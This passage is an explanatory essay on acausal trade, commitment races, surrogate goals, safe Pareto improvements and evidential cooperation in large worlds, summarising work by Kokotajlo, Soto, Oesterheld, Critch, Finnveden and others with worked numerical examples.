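She might have avoided this by studying him for longer, but if she had discovered that he was committed, she would have given in. She does better to commit while she still thinks he probably hasn't, and he is in the same position. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop or continue. Both gain from a long game, but each has a reason to stop just before the other does. Agents in a commitment race would likewise benefit as a group from learning more before they commit, but each gains by committing sooner.

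He thinks acausal bargaining makes the pressure worse. An agent can't bluff a partner that can model its thoughts, and the partner may respond to a commitment as soon as the agent makes it.

Even a commitment that sounds purely defensive can lead to conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two artificial agents that each resolve, after a little thought about game theory, to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as the threshold. Because their thresholds differ, they go to war when they meet years later.

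The earlier bargain between Alice and Bob shows how small the difference could be. If each insists on whichever of these two solutions is better for them, Alice asks for 0.35 more than Bob thinks fair, and Bob asks for 0.18 more than Alice thinks fair. This mismatch did little harm when each simply acted on a different rule, but it becomes dangerous once both have promised to punish it.

One objection is that a clever agent would foresee the disaster. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early applies before the agent has thought it through. Another objection is that people seldom carry out ruinous threats. He answers that most people can't bind themselves to do so. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but fortunately she couldn't make herself do it. A program, however, can alter its own code to bind itself.

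He said he held his claims weakly and wasn't certain that the problem is big, but the argument does establish that agents can have a motive to commit too soon. The strength of that motive depends on their initial beliefs about each other, and nobody has evidence about what distant agents believe.

### Refusing to look

An agent could also try to protect itself by staying ignorant. If the sculptor never thinks about planters, their threats can't affect her work. A planter who understands this gains nothing by threatening her, so he grows his tree and she carves her statue.

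Deliberate ignorance works the same way as a commitment to refuse, and it has the same weakness. The man threatening the sculptor can still model her, and if he has committed to smashing statues whenever a sculptor fails to plant trees, he will smash five. She will have lost the chance to limit the damage by giving in.

The reason for her ignorance also matters. A sculptor who shuts her eyes because she fears threats has already reacted to them. A planter could adopt a policy of smashing statues whenever a sculptor deliberately looks away. If she thinks of this before looking away, doing so no longer seems safe. If she doesn't, the policy can't influence her, so he has no reason to adopt it. Ignorance therefore best protects an agent that never reasoned far enough to consider it as a defence.

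Agents may also find it hard to stay as ignorant as they intend. The sculptor can learn something about planters without running a detailed simulation. If she thinks about what a planter would have reason to do, she has made a rough prediction, and her decision may start to depend on it.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post from April 2025, argued that an agent can easily resist acausal influence through deliberate ignorance, by not simulating the other agent until it has made its own commitment. Within days, the writer reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and claimed only that the proposal might stop a small overlap between two agents' demands from escalating into a disaster. The writer seems right to have narrowed the claim, because two agents that commit before simulating each other are safe from each other's influence but can still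 make incompatible commitments.

Ignorance also prevents the sculptor from making any good trades. Suppose a fraction f of planters would offer ten statues for her trees, and the rest would threaten her if they expected her to give in. We assume they all predict her correctly.

| Sculptor's policy | Statues she can expect | If f is 0.05 | If f is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores all planters | 1 | 1 | 1 |
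| Accepts offers and gives in to threats | 10f | 0.5 | 5 |
| Accepts offers and refuses threats | 1 + 9f | 1.45 | 5.5 |

Ignoring planters is better than trading and giving in only if fewer than one planter in ten makes offers. It is never better than accepting offers and refusing threats. So as a form of protection, ignorance suits an agent that can't tell threats from offers, or can't trust itself to refuse the threats. (An agent might also ignore possible partners just to save effort.)

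### What updatelessness adds

An updateless agent seems able to examine a threat in full detail without being harmed by what it learns. It chose its policy before looking, so it can still refuse.

Yudkowsky argued that an updateless agent should never need to stay ignorant, because it responds to new information in the way its earlier self would have wanted. The exception would be if another agent accepted a loss in order to punish the updateless agent for knowing something. He was replying to *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, a 2024 post in which Martín Soto portrayed updateless agents as scared of learning too much.

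Soto agreed that updateless agents can learn, but was concerned about how they decide which facts their actions should depend on. If the sculptor lets her action depend on whether the planter is committed, she can avoid the worst outcome by giving in when he is. But a planter who foresees this has a reason to commit. If her action doesn't depend on his commitment, he can't use it to pressure her, but she may lose five statues. Soto argued that no rule for making this choice is right for every agent regardless of its beliefs. An updateless agent has to rely on its prior, the probabilities it started with, and agents with different priors may choose policies that clash.

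In the earlier example, the sculptor committed if she thought there was less than a one in nine chance that the planter had. Suppose both agents are updateless and each starts out thinking that the other probably hasn't committed. Given their priors, her best policy is to refuse whatever happens, and his is to threaten whatever happens. Because they are updateless, both will keep to these policies even if they later learn everything about each other, and the result will be the worst one for both.

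One reader suggested a compromise where an agent updates on what it works out by thinking but not on what it observes. It would then never have a reason to avoid thinking. Soto doubts that anyone can sharply separate the two kinds of information, and he points out that agents who don't accept the compromise could exploit those who do. The sculptor would be very vulnerable, because everything she knows about the planter comes from reasoning. If she worked out that he was committed to threatening her, she would update on that and give in.

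Soto also disputes that sufficiently intelligent agents are bound to find a solution. As a Go program improves, it finds it easier to beat humans but not copies of itself. He thinks bargaining is more like playing a copy, since smarter agents get better both at coordinating and at taking a little more than their share. An optimist would have to show that coordination improves faster.

### Commitments with conditions

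If rigid commitments conflict, agents could make flexible ones instead. In its 2026 *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research organisation that studies conflict between AI systems, imagines two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource. Neither can immediately check what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand and together claim 120 per cent.

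Each AI could add a condition that it will drop its demand if the other has made an incompatible one. But an opponent that knows about the condition can demand 60 per cent and wait for the first AI to back down, so each may conclude that it is safer to leave the condition out.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) shows how this can happen even when programs can read each other's code. Suppose two people use programs to agree on a time to meet. There are three slots. The first is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, the second is worth 1 to the first person and 3 to the second, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the programs don't agree, both people get nothing. If each person thinks the other's program will probably insist on the other's favourite slot but yield to a program that always insists on its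 own user's favourite, each person's best reply is to submit a program that always insists. If both people reason like this, their programs never agree and both get nothing.

DiGiovanni and colleagues propose adding a second stage. Each program first works out what would happen if both followed their original instructions. If the result is wasteful, each proposes an outcome that is better for at least one of them and worse for neither, and they adopt it if the proposals match. Here both could fall back on the third slot and get 1 each without lowering their opening demands.

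The result assumes that people are certain nobody will treat them worse for being willing to renegotiate. They must also propose the same improvement, which could restart the argument about who gets what. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that if people use programs that can propose whole sets of acceptable outcomes, and some further assumptions hold, each person can be sure of getting at least as much as they would from the efficient outcome that is worst for them. In the scheduling example that is 1 each, well short of 3 but better than not meeting.

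### Making a clash less harmful

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) call a change "safe" if it is sure to leave nobody worse off, however the players would otherwise have played. The players don't need to predict who would have won or agree on what would have been fair.

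In their example, two countries both want a desert with oil under it. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert, and a commission that wants to be effective will raise an army. If both commissions demand it, the countries go to war. The countries can instead tell their commissions to raise no armies but to treat a clash of demands as if it were as bad as war.

| | Each country's payoff with armies | Each country's payoff under the new instructions |
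|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3 | 1 |
| One demands it | 2 for that country, 0 for the other | 2 for that country, 0 for the other |
| Neither demands it | 1 | 1 |

The commissions are still instructed to count a clash as −3, so they have the same reasons to be cautious or bold as before and should make the same demands. The only difference is that if both demand the desert, the countries get 1 each instead of a war. If each commission would have demanded it a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. The change is safe even if nobody can estimate how often they would have clashed.

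The argument depends on two assumptions about the commissions. The first is that they never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and that removing such an option wouldn't change how they play. The second is that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels and the scale of the payoffs. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that the first assumption becomes implausible if the commissions can make further commitments. The second could fail if some options stand out because of their names or history.

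Each country must also make its instruction conditional on the other's, because a country that disarmed alone would get −5 against an army, and its opponent would get 5. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such an arrangement can be stable if the countries can read each other's instructions and the original game would have given each at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent.

The same idea applies to threats. Suppose the sculptor has five clay pots that she cares nothing about, and she adopts a policy of responding to threats against the pots exactly as she would to threats against the old statues. The planter can then get trees from her just as often by threatening the pots. If she refuses, he smashes the pots, and she still has her new statue and all the old ones. CLR calls something an agent chooses to protect in this way a "surrogate goal".

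The planter has to prefer threatening the pots, so he should lose slightly less by smashing them than by smashing the statues. If he loses much less, she has made threats less risky for him. Threatening the statues is worthwhile only if he thinks there is more than a 1 in 11 chance that she will give in, because he risks losing his tree. If he could smash the pots in an afternoon and still grow the tree, he would have little reason not to threaten everyone.

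CLR also worries that agents may demand more once they expect a clash to do less harm. Others would then agree to a safe improvement only if agreeing didn't encourage higher demands, and how they would ensure that is still an open question. Even a surrogate goal that works perfectly doesn't help when the sculptor gives in, because she still plants ten trees for nothing and ends up one statue below her baseline.

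### Recent work on safe improvements

Later studies look for safe improvements in more situations. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the idea to anyone who chooses which game other people will play, such as the designer of an auction. In some cases, the designer can show that one game will turn out better than another without knowing how the players would play either one. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) replaces instructions to representatives with promises that others can check after the game.

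Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, have the players settle their dispute in a symbolic game first. Each might write a move on paper, after the players have committed to what they will really do for each pair of written moves. If they can also commit to paying each other, safe Pareto improvements are much more common in randomly generated games. Being able to commit to destroying some of their own winnings also helps, because it lets them reproduce the original game's incentives more exactly. If an outsider will buy a contract that depends on the result, almost any game whose total payoff can vary allows a safe improvement.

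Most of these methods are hard to use from an island. The sculptor and the planter can't sign anything or pay an outsider, and neither can check afterwards whether the other kept a promise. They could still use policies like the one about the pots, provided each can predict the other well enough to know the policy exists, because a planter who doesn't know about it will go on threatening the statues.

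The order in which agents adopt their policies may also matter. CLR suggests that surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitment. An agent that hurries to commit to refusal could therefore lose the chance to make refusal less harmful, and one that ignores its partners altogether would never learn that it had the chance.

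## When the cost of looking for partners justifies ignoring them

To look for partners, an agent has to estimate who exists, what they want and how they decide, without any evidence from them. This takes effort that the agent could have spent on its own goals. The argument that an agent can safely decline an offer was based on the assumption that thinking about the offer takes no effort.

In the worked example, an agent with 10 units expects 10.7 if it helps and 10.3 if it doesn't. Suppose working this out uses k units, and the partner treats an agent that ignores it just like one that declines.

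| | k = 0 | k = 0.2 | k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigates and helps | 10.7 | 10.5 | 10.2 |
| Investigates and declines | 10.3 | 10.1 | 9.8 |
| Ignores possible partners | 10.3 | 10.3 | 10.3 |

Investigating is worthwhile only if it uses up less than the 0.4 that the agent gains by helping. The table also shows that declining is not always safe. An agent that uses up 0.5 considering a trade and then declines it is left with 9.8, less than the 10 it would have had with no partner, because of the resources it spent on thinking and not because the partner took anything.

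The agent also has to spend resources on an investigation before it knows what it will find. If only one investigation in four finds a trade worth 0.4, an investigation is worth 0.1 on average.

The agent could instead help without investigating. Suppose it gains 0.4 by helping a partner whose q0 is 0.1 and loses 0.2 by helping one whose q0 is 0.3. If the two are equally common, helping blindly gains 0.1 on average, so an agent that doesn't investigate should still help. If three partners in four have a q0 of 0.3, helping blindly loses 0.05 on average, and the agent should ignore them all unless the cost of looking is below 0.1. A high cost of looking therefore justifies ignoring partners only if the agent also expects to lose by helping them blindly.

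### Partners nobody has met

The sculptor and the planter somehow knew all about each other, but in LessWrong's description of acausal trade, each agent may not even have direct evidence that the other exists. One forum sceptic complained that most discussions start with two agents who can model each other in detail, when each would know only what it could deduce about the other from its general picture of the universe.

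If describing what an agent wants takes 300 yes-or-no answers, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible sets of wants, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Each further question doubles the total. Another sceptic concluded that acausal trade can only work in toy problems, because as an agent becomes more complex, the range of possible goals grows much faster than its ability to reason about them.

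An agent can estimate what agents want in general instead of considering every possible partner separately, so this is not decisive. A commenter on Critch's *Acausal normalcy* (2023) suggested inferring how values are distributed across the universe, treating one's own values as one sample among countless others. A sculptor who relied on that sample alone would conclude that most agents in the universe like statues.

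The partner may also be unable to tell which of two equally likely agents it is dealing with. It may then have to divide its help between them, so each unanswered yes-or-no question halves what it can offer. A forum commenter made this point about how much distant civilisations could offer for ours. In the worked example, the partner's help justifies giving up at most 2.4. One unanswered question reduces that to 1.2, less than the 2 given up by helping, and ten reduce it to about 0.002.

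Several traders might share the cost of an investigation, although the sculptor can't, because she is alone on her island. *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* describes a hypothetical simulation of a world like ours, made for entertainment. The simulation would also show who ends up with power, what they value and whether they want to trade, and its owner could sell this information to people looking for partners. If the simulation cost 40 units to produce and was worth 0.4 to each buyer, the owner would need more than a hundred buyers to make a profit.

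### Rival partners

Even if the sculptor finds some reason to think a planter exists, she may have an equally good reason to think somebody else will reward her for doing the opposite.

A forum discussion imagined a lost civilisation that cared about apples in particular places. Its descendants might give money to your favourite charity if you put an apple in the right spot. A sceptic replied that perhaps half of the civilisations that cared about that spot would want it kept free of apples, and might fund something you hate if you put one there.

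We can add a rival to the gain condition. The expected gain from the partner is the probability that it exists, times the dependence, times the value of its help. The expected loss from the rival is the same product for the rival, with dependence now meaning how much more likely the rival is to help if the agent doesn't help the partner. Helping the partner is worthwhile only if the expected gain exceeds the expected loss by more than what the agent gives up by helping.

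In the worked example, the partner's side is 0.5 × 0.8 × 6 = 2.4 and the cost is 2. Suppose the rival's help is also worth 6 and its dependence is also 0.8.

| Chance that the rival exists | Partner's side | Rival's side | Net gain from helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.05 | 2.4 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 0.48 | −0.08 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.4 | −2 |

The two demands cancel exactly when the two products are equal, as in the last row. The agent should then do what it would have done with no partner. Helping can be a mistake even when the demands cancel only partly. In this example, a slightly more than 1 in 12 chance that the rival exists is enough to make it one.

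The demands can cancel even when their probabilities are unequal, if another difference makes up for it. For example, a rival that is half as likely to exist as the partner, but whose help is worth twice as much, balances the partner exactly if its dependence is the same.

An agent with no evidence about either doesn't know that they are equally likely. It might give them equal probabilities, but a little general reasoning may favour one side. For example, agents that want room and resources for themselves are probably more common than agents that want everyone to go without.

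### The comparison with Pascal's wager

Several forum writers have compared the rivals to the gods in the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that a person should live as a believer because the possible reward is infinite and the sacrifice is finite. Critics answer that a different god might reward different worship, or might reward honest doubt, so the argument supports too many religions at once.

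The objection is a bigger problem for Pascal than for acausal traders. Pascal can't answer it by showing that his god is more likely than the others, because nine tenths of an infinite reward is no larger than one tenth of it by the usual rules for infinite quantities. With finite payoffs, a partner that is nine times as likely to exist as an otherwise identical rival counts for nine times as much in the expected-value calculation.

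Small differences matter more in a very large universe. Suppose the partners' side exceeds the rivals' side by only 0.001 units per pair, but a single act by the agent is evidence about a million pairs. The total is 1,000 units, far more than the 2 that the agent gives up (although under EDT the losses of like-minded agents also grow with the universe). So in such a universe, we can't dismiss trade just because the demands roughly cancel.

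The agent would still have to find out which side is larger. If its estimate for each pair could be wrong by 0.01 in either direction, and the error is the same for every pair, it can't tell which side is larger when they differ by only 0.001. So the problem of rivals is largely another problem of limited resources, because an agent can often be sure that two demands are unequal without having the resources to find out which is stronger.

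### Discounting instead of ignoring

A forum writer argued in 2026 that an agent with weak information should offer less rather than refuse to trade. Every trade involves some risk that the other side won't deliver, and people offer less when they are less sure. On this view, an agent should trade whenever it gives up less than p × (q1 − q0) × b. If p × (q1 − q0) falls from 0.4 to 0.04 in the worked example, the most the agent should give up falls from 2.4 to 0.24. The writer accepted that, by the same reasoning, prayer could be a good bet for someone who thinks it likely enough to work.

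This is the gain condition again, and it is correct but incomplete. Investigating doesn't take less effort just because the agent should give up less. If the partner's help justifies giving up only 0.24, that amount has to cover both the help the agent gives in return and the investigation, and weaker signals are usually harder to interpret. The discount also doesn't deal with rivals, because the agent is then unsure which act to choose as well as how much to give.

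A very large promised payoff doesn't necessarily justify pursuing a trade with a tiny chance of success. In the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for five dollars and threatens to kill an enormous number of people if he doesn't get it. The forum entry *Pascal's mugging* gives several replies. One is that the chance of his carrying out the threat falls in proportion to the number of people he threatens, so a larger number gives no stronger reason to pay. Another is to accept that paying may be right, because people have poor intuitions about very large and very small numbers.

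Supporters of evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) deny that their case is like the mugger's. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds potential objections*, a companion to Chi and Aldred's introduction, borrows an example from Oesterheld. A box holds 1,000,000 balls, and each draw has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being blue. Any particular ball is probably not blue, but the box almost certainly contains plenty of blue balls. In the same way, a small chance of influencing each of very many agents can make it nearly certain that an agent influences some of them. The comparison fails if the agent influences either everyone or nobody, as might happen if the main doubt is whether acausal influence exists at all.

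The companion piece also describes the evidentialist's wager, an argument by MacAskill and colleagues that even people who favour CDT may have to take EDT seriously. An agent unsure which theory is right should weigh each theory's recommendation by how likely the theory is and how much is at stake. Much more is at stake under EDT, because the agent's choice is evidence about the choices of many other agents, so even a small credence in EDT could determine what the agent should do. The companion piece rejects such wagers for someone almost certain of CDT, but adds that this certainty isn't justified.

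High stakes can also leave an agent with no idea what to do. One commenter imagined an agent who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that acausal influence is real. Some action is worth 10²⁰ if it isn't real, and anywhere from −5 × 10⁵⁰ to 10⁵¹ if it is. The action's expected value is then somewhere between about −5 × 10⁴⁹ and 10⁵⁰, and the 10²⁰, the only value the agent was sure of, hardly affects that range.

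The companion piece replies that our actions would have these unpredictable effects even if we never thought about them, and that other ways of doing good face similar uncertainty. Both points seem right, but they give the agent a reason to investigate only if investigating is likely to narrow the range of possible effects.

### Reasoning about norms

Critch thinks an agent can avoid much of the work of looking for partners by not studying them individually. In *Acausal normalcy*, he recommends reasoning about other civilisations instead of simulating them, because a written argument, such as one using Payor's lemma, can avoid an endless series of nested simulations. He also recommends working out what a great many civilisations would value or tolerate, so that one act can earn a response from all of them. He compares this to moral philosophy, in which people have long asked what reflective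 beings ought to do.

Norms may also have fewer opponents than ordinary trades do. An agent that wants more trees could easily have a counterpart that wants fewer, but few agents want strangers to invade their territory.

Commenters disagreed about whether this would work. One defended the idea, arguing that we can roughly predict people's behaviour by thinking about governments, cultures and economies, without simulating every citizen. Another answered that distant civilisations probably don't follow patterns simple enough to reason about, and that trading with arbitrary partners would require perfectly accurate simulations. The first conceded that this was possible, since some of the stronger reasons to expect such patterns come from the physics of our own universe.

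A third commenter asked why civilisations would settle on norms when they could merge all their goals into a single utility function. Critch answered that merging also requires norms. The civilisations would have to decide whether to add their utilities or multiply them, and what to do about an agent that had exaggerated its preferences to get more weight. The same commenter suspected that most participants might be AI systems that other civilisations had created by accident, which would make their norms even harder to guess.

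Someone else asked why aliens would respect our boundaries when we have so little to offer them. Critch's approach depends on an answer, because a norm helps a weak agent only if strong agents also follow it. Another commenter doubted that simulation would disappear, because a civilisation that had reasoned as far as it usefully could might still learn something by running a few simulations.

Even if Critch is right, his norms would take little effort partly because they require little of agents. A norm against invading other people's territory gives the sculptor no reason to plant trees and the planter no reason to carve statues. The sculptor might benefit from living among agents who leave each other alone, but she still wouldn't get the ten statues. One commenter wondered how far Critch's proposal differs from ECL, which doesn't need simulations either. The two overlap, but under ECL an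 agent is supposed to actively advance other agents' values.

### Probes with a common origin

Looking for partners is much easier if they all started in the same place. One forum commenter described a case in which an agent would be "obviously foolish" to refuse even to consider acausal trade:

1. Several factions on Earth can't agree what to do with distant space, so they divide it up. Each sends probes to its own share, carrying agents that pursue its values.
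2. When the probes arrive, they build enormous computers, at first just to work out how best to pursue those values.
3. They use the computers to simulate the agents on the other probes. They may also see light from parts of space that the expansion of the universe has put out of their reach, and learn what the other probes have to work with.
4. Many of them conclude that they would do better if they could swap places.
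5. Each does what another faction wants if its simulations make it likely enough that the other agent will do the same in return.

For example, a probe that wants statues might have landed among planets with deep soil, while one that wants trees landed among bare rock. Each knows that the other was launched, what its builders wanted and how they designed it to make decisions. With the figures from the worked example, helping a partner that is certain to exist is worth 0.8 × 6 − 2 = 2.8, seven times the original gain. The investigation also takes less effort, because most of the answers were available before launch. Each probe is dealing with a particular partner, so it has less reason to worry about imaginary rivals.

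The factions could make the trade more reliable before the probes left. In *Anthropic decision theory* (2011), Armstrong imagines a brand that compels its bearers to cooperate with one another. He points out that a common ancestor would want all its descendants to have every such brand. Even a builder who follows CDT could therefore have causal reasons to launch probes that trade acausally.

The commenter admitted that the set-up was stacked in favour of trade and was meant only to show that such a case is possible. The commenter also thought it plausible that limits on simulation would rule out trade between separate universes. The example does show that "never consider acausal trade" is a bad rule to apply to every agent in every situation. But it doesn't show that the sculptor should look for the planter, because she has no launch records for him.

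### Ignoring partners for now or for good

If looking for partners takes too many resources today, it may take fewer later. Suppose the investigation in the worked example lowers the agent's payoff by 0.5 now but will lower it by only 0.1 in a few years. An agent that investigates now and then helps loses 0.1 overall. If it waits, it gains 0.3, as long as the trade is still available. If it refuses all such trades, it gains nothing at either time. When the agent loses nothing by waiting, even a small chance that the trade will still be available makes waiting better than ruling the trade out.

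There are some reasons to expect the search for partners to get easier. The writer who proposed discounting pointed out that craters on Mars would once have looked random, but people later learned to read them as signs of water. Better theories and faster computers might similarly let future agents infer more about places they can't reach. Critch adds that widely shared norms probably allow civilisations to take their time, since everyone would prefer norms that newcomers can discover before they have to follow them.

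Postponing the decision may even bring a sculptor help before she has made it, because a planter might carve statues for her if he foresees that she will accept his terms next year. If she refuses all such trades, she gives up that possible help but never has to think about the subject again.

But an agent that waits may miss its chance to trade. A partner may respond only to what the agent does this year, and by the time the agent decides, it may no longer have the resources it could have given. If people meanwhile build powerful AI systems with fixed views about acausal trade, the builders may have lost their chance to influence what happens.

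An agent can also learn too much while it waits. Lukas Finnveden explains in *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) that people who follow EDT can only influence what they haven't yet learned about. If the sculptor finds out exactly what distant planters do in the intervening years, her choice will no longer be evidence about them, as happened when she received proof in December that the ten statues existed. An evidential agent that wants to preserve its influence may therefore have to postpone some of its research as well as its decision.

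An agent could instead commit to cooperating before it learns more. Some supporters of ECL think a few early commitments may be worthwhile for this reason. But an agent that commits early commits when it knows least about its partners. Finnveden's list of mistakes that humanity might not be able to undo includes unwise commitments made by people who believe they are in a commitment race.

### What supporters of ECL recommend today

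Treutlein thinks ECL could have important implications for what altruists should prioritise, but its supporters mostly don't recommend trying to trade with distant civilisations now. Finnveden would leave most questions to future decision-makers, who will know more about what other civilisations value and will have more immediate decisions to make about how to use the universe. He wants humanity to understand the subject deeply eventually, but for now he is mainly interested in whether anything is urgent, such as preventing irreversible mistakes. He mentions the possibility of keeping early AI systems from thinking about these topics until both they and we are more competent.

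He does suggest that people who care about what happens throughout the universe should be somewhat less concerned about whether their own values win out over other people's values of the same kind. He tentatively suggests giving those other values at least 10 per cent as much weight as their own. He also estimates that ECL could make it 1.5 to 10 times as valuable to ensure that any AI systems that don't share human values treat alien civilisations well. But he expects only minor changes to how much people should prioritise preventing human extinction.

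He calls all this speculative and isn't particularly confident in any single claim. Oesterheld has estimated in conversation that acting on ECL benefits his values about as much as multiplying his resources, and those of like-minded agents he influences, by 1.5 to 5. These are personal judgements, and nobody can check them against what distant agents do.

The discussion of *Evidential cooperation in large worlds potential objections* shows how much disagreement remains even among interested readers. One reader thought people were unlikely to solve decision theory in time to specify how an AI should handle ECL, and preferred to make sure that AI systems are good at philosophy and let them work out the theory before making any decisions that depend on it. Chi, one of ECL's main advocates, largely agreed, and attributed not committing fully to the work partly to a lack of exciting ideas for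 what to do.

Another reader questioned whether very different agents will all see themselves as facing the same choice, namely whether to commit to benefiting the combined values of everyone who cooperates in this way. The case for acting at all assumes that they will. The reader found this assumption plausible enough to count somewhat in ECL's favour but was not convinced. If distant agents frame the decision differently, our commitment is much weaker evidence that they make it too.

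The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) and its predecessor did some of the research on ECL. The subject is not currently one of CLR's research priorities, according to its *Overview*, which lists publications on ECL from 2017 to 2025.
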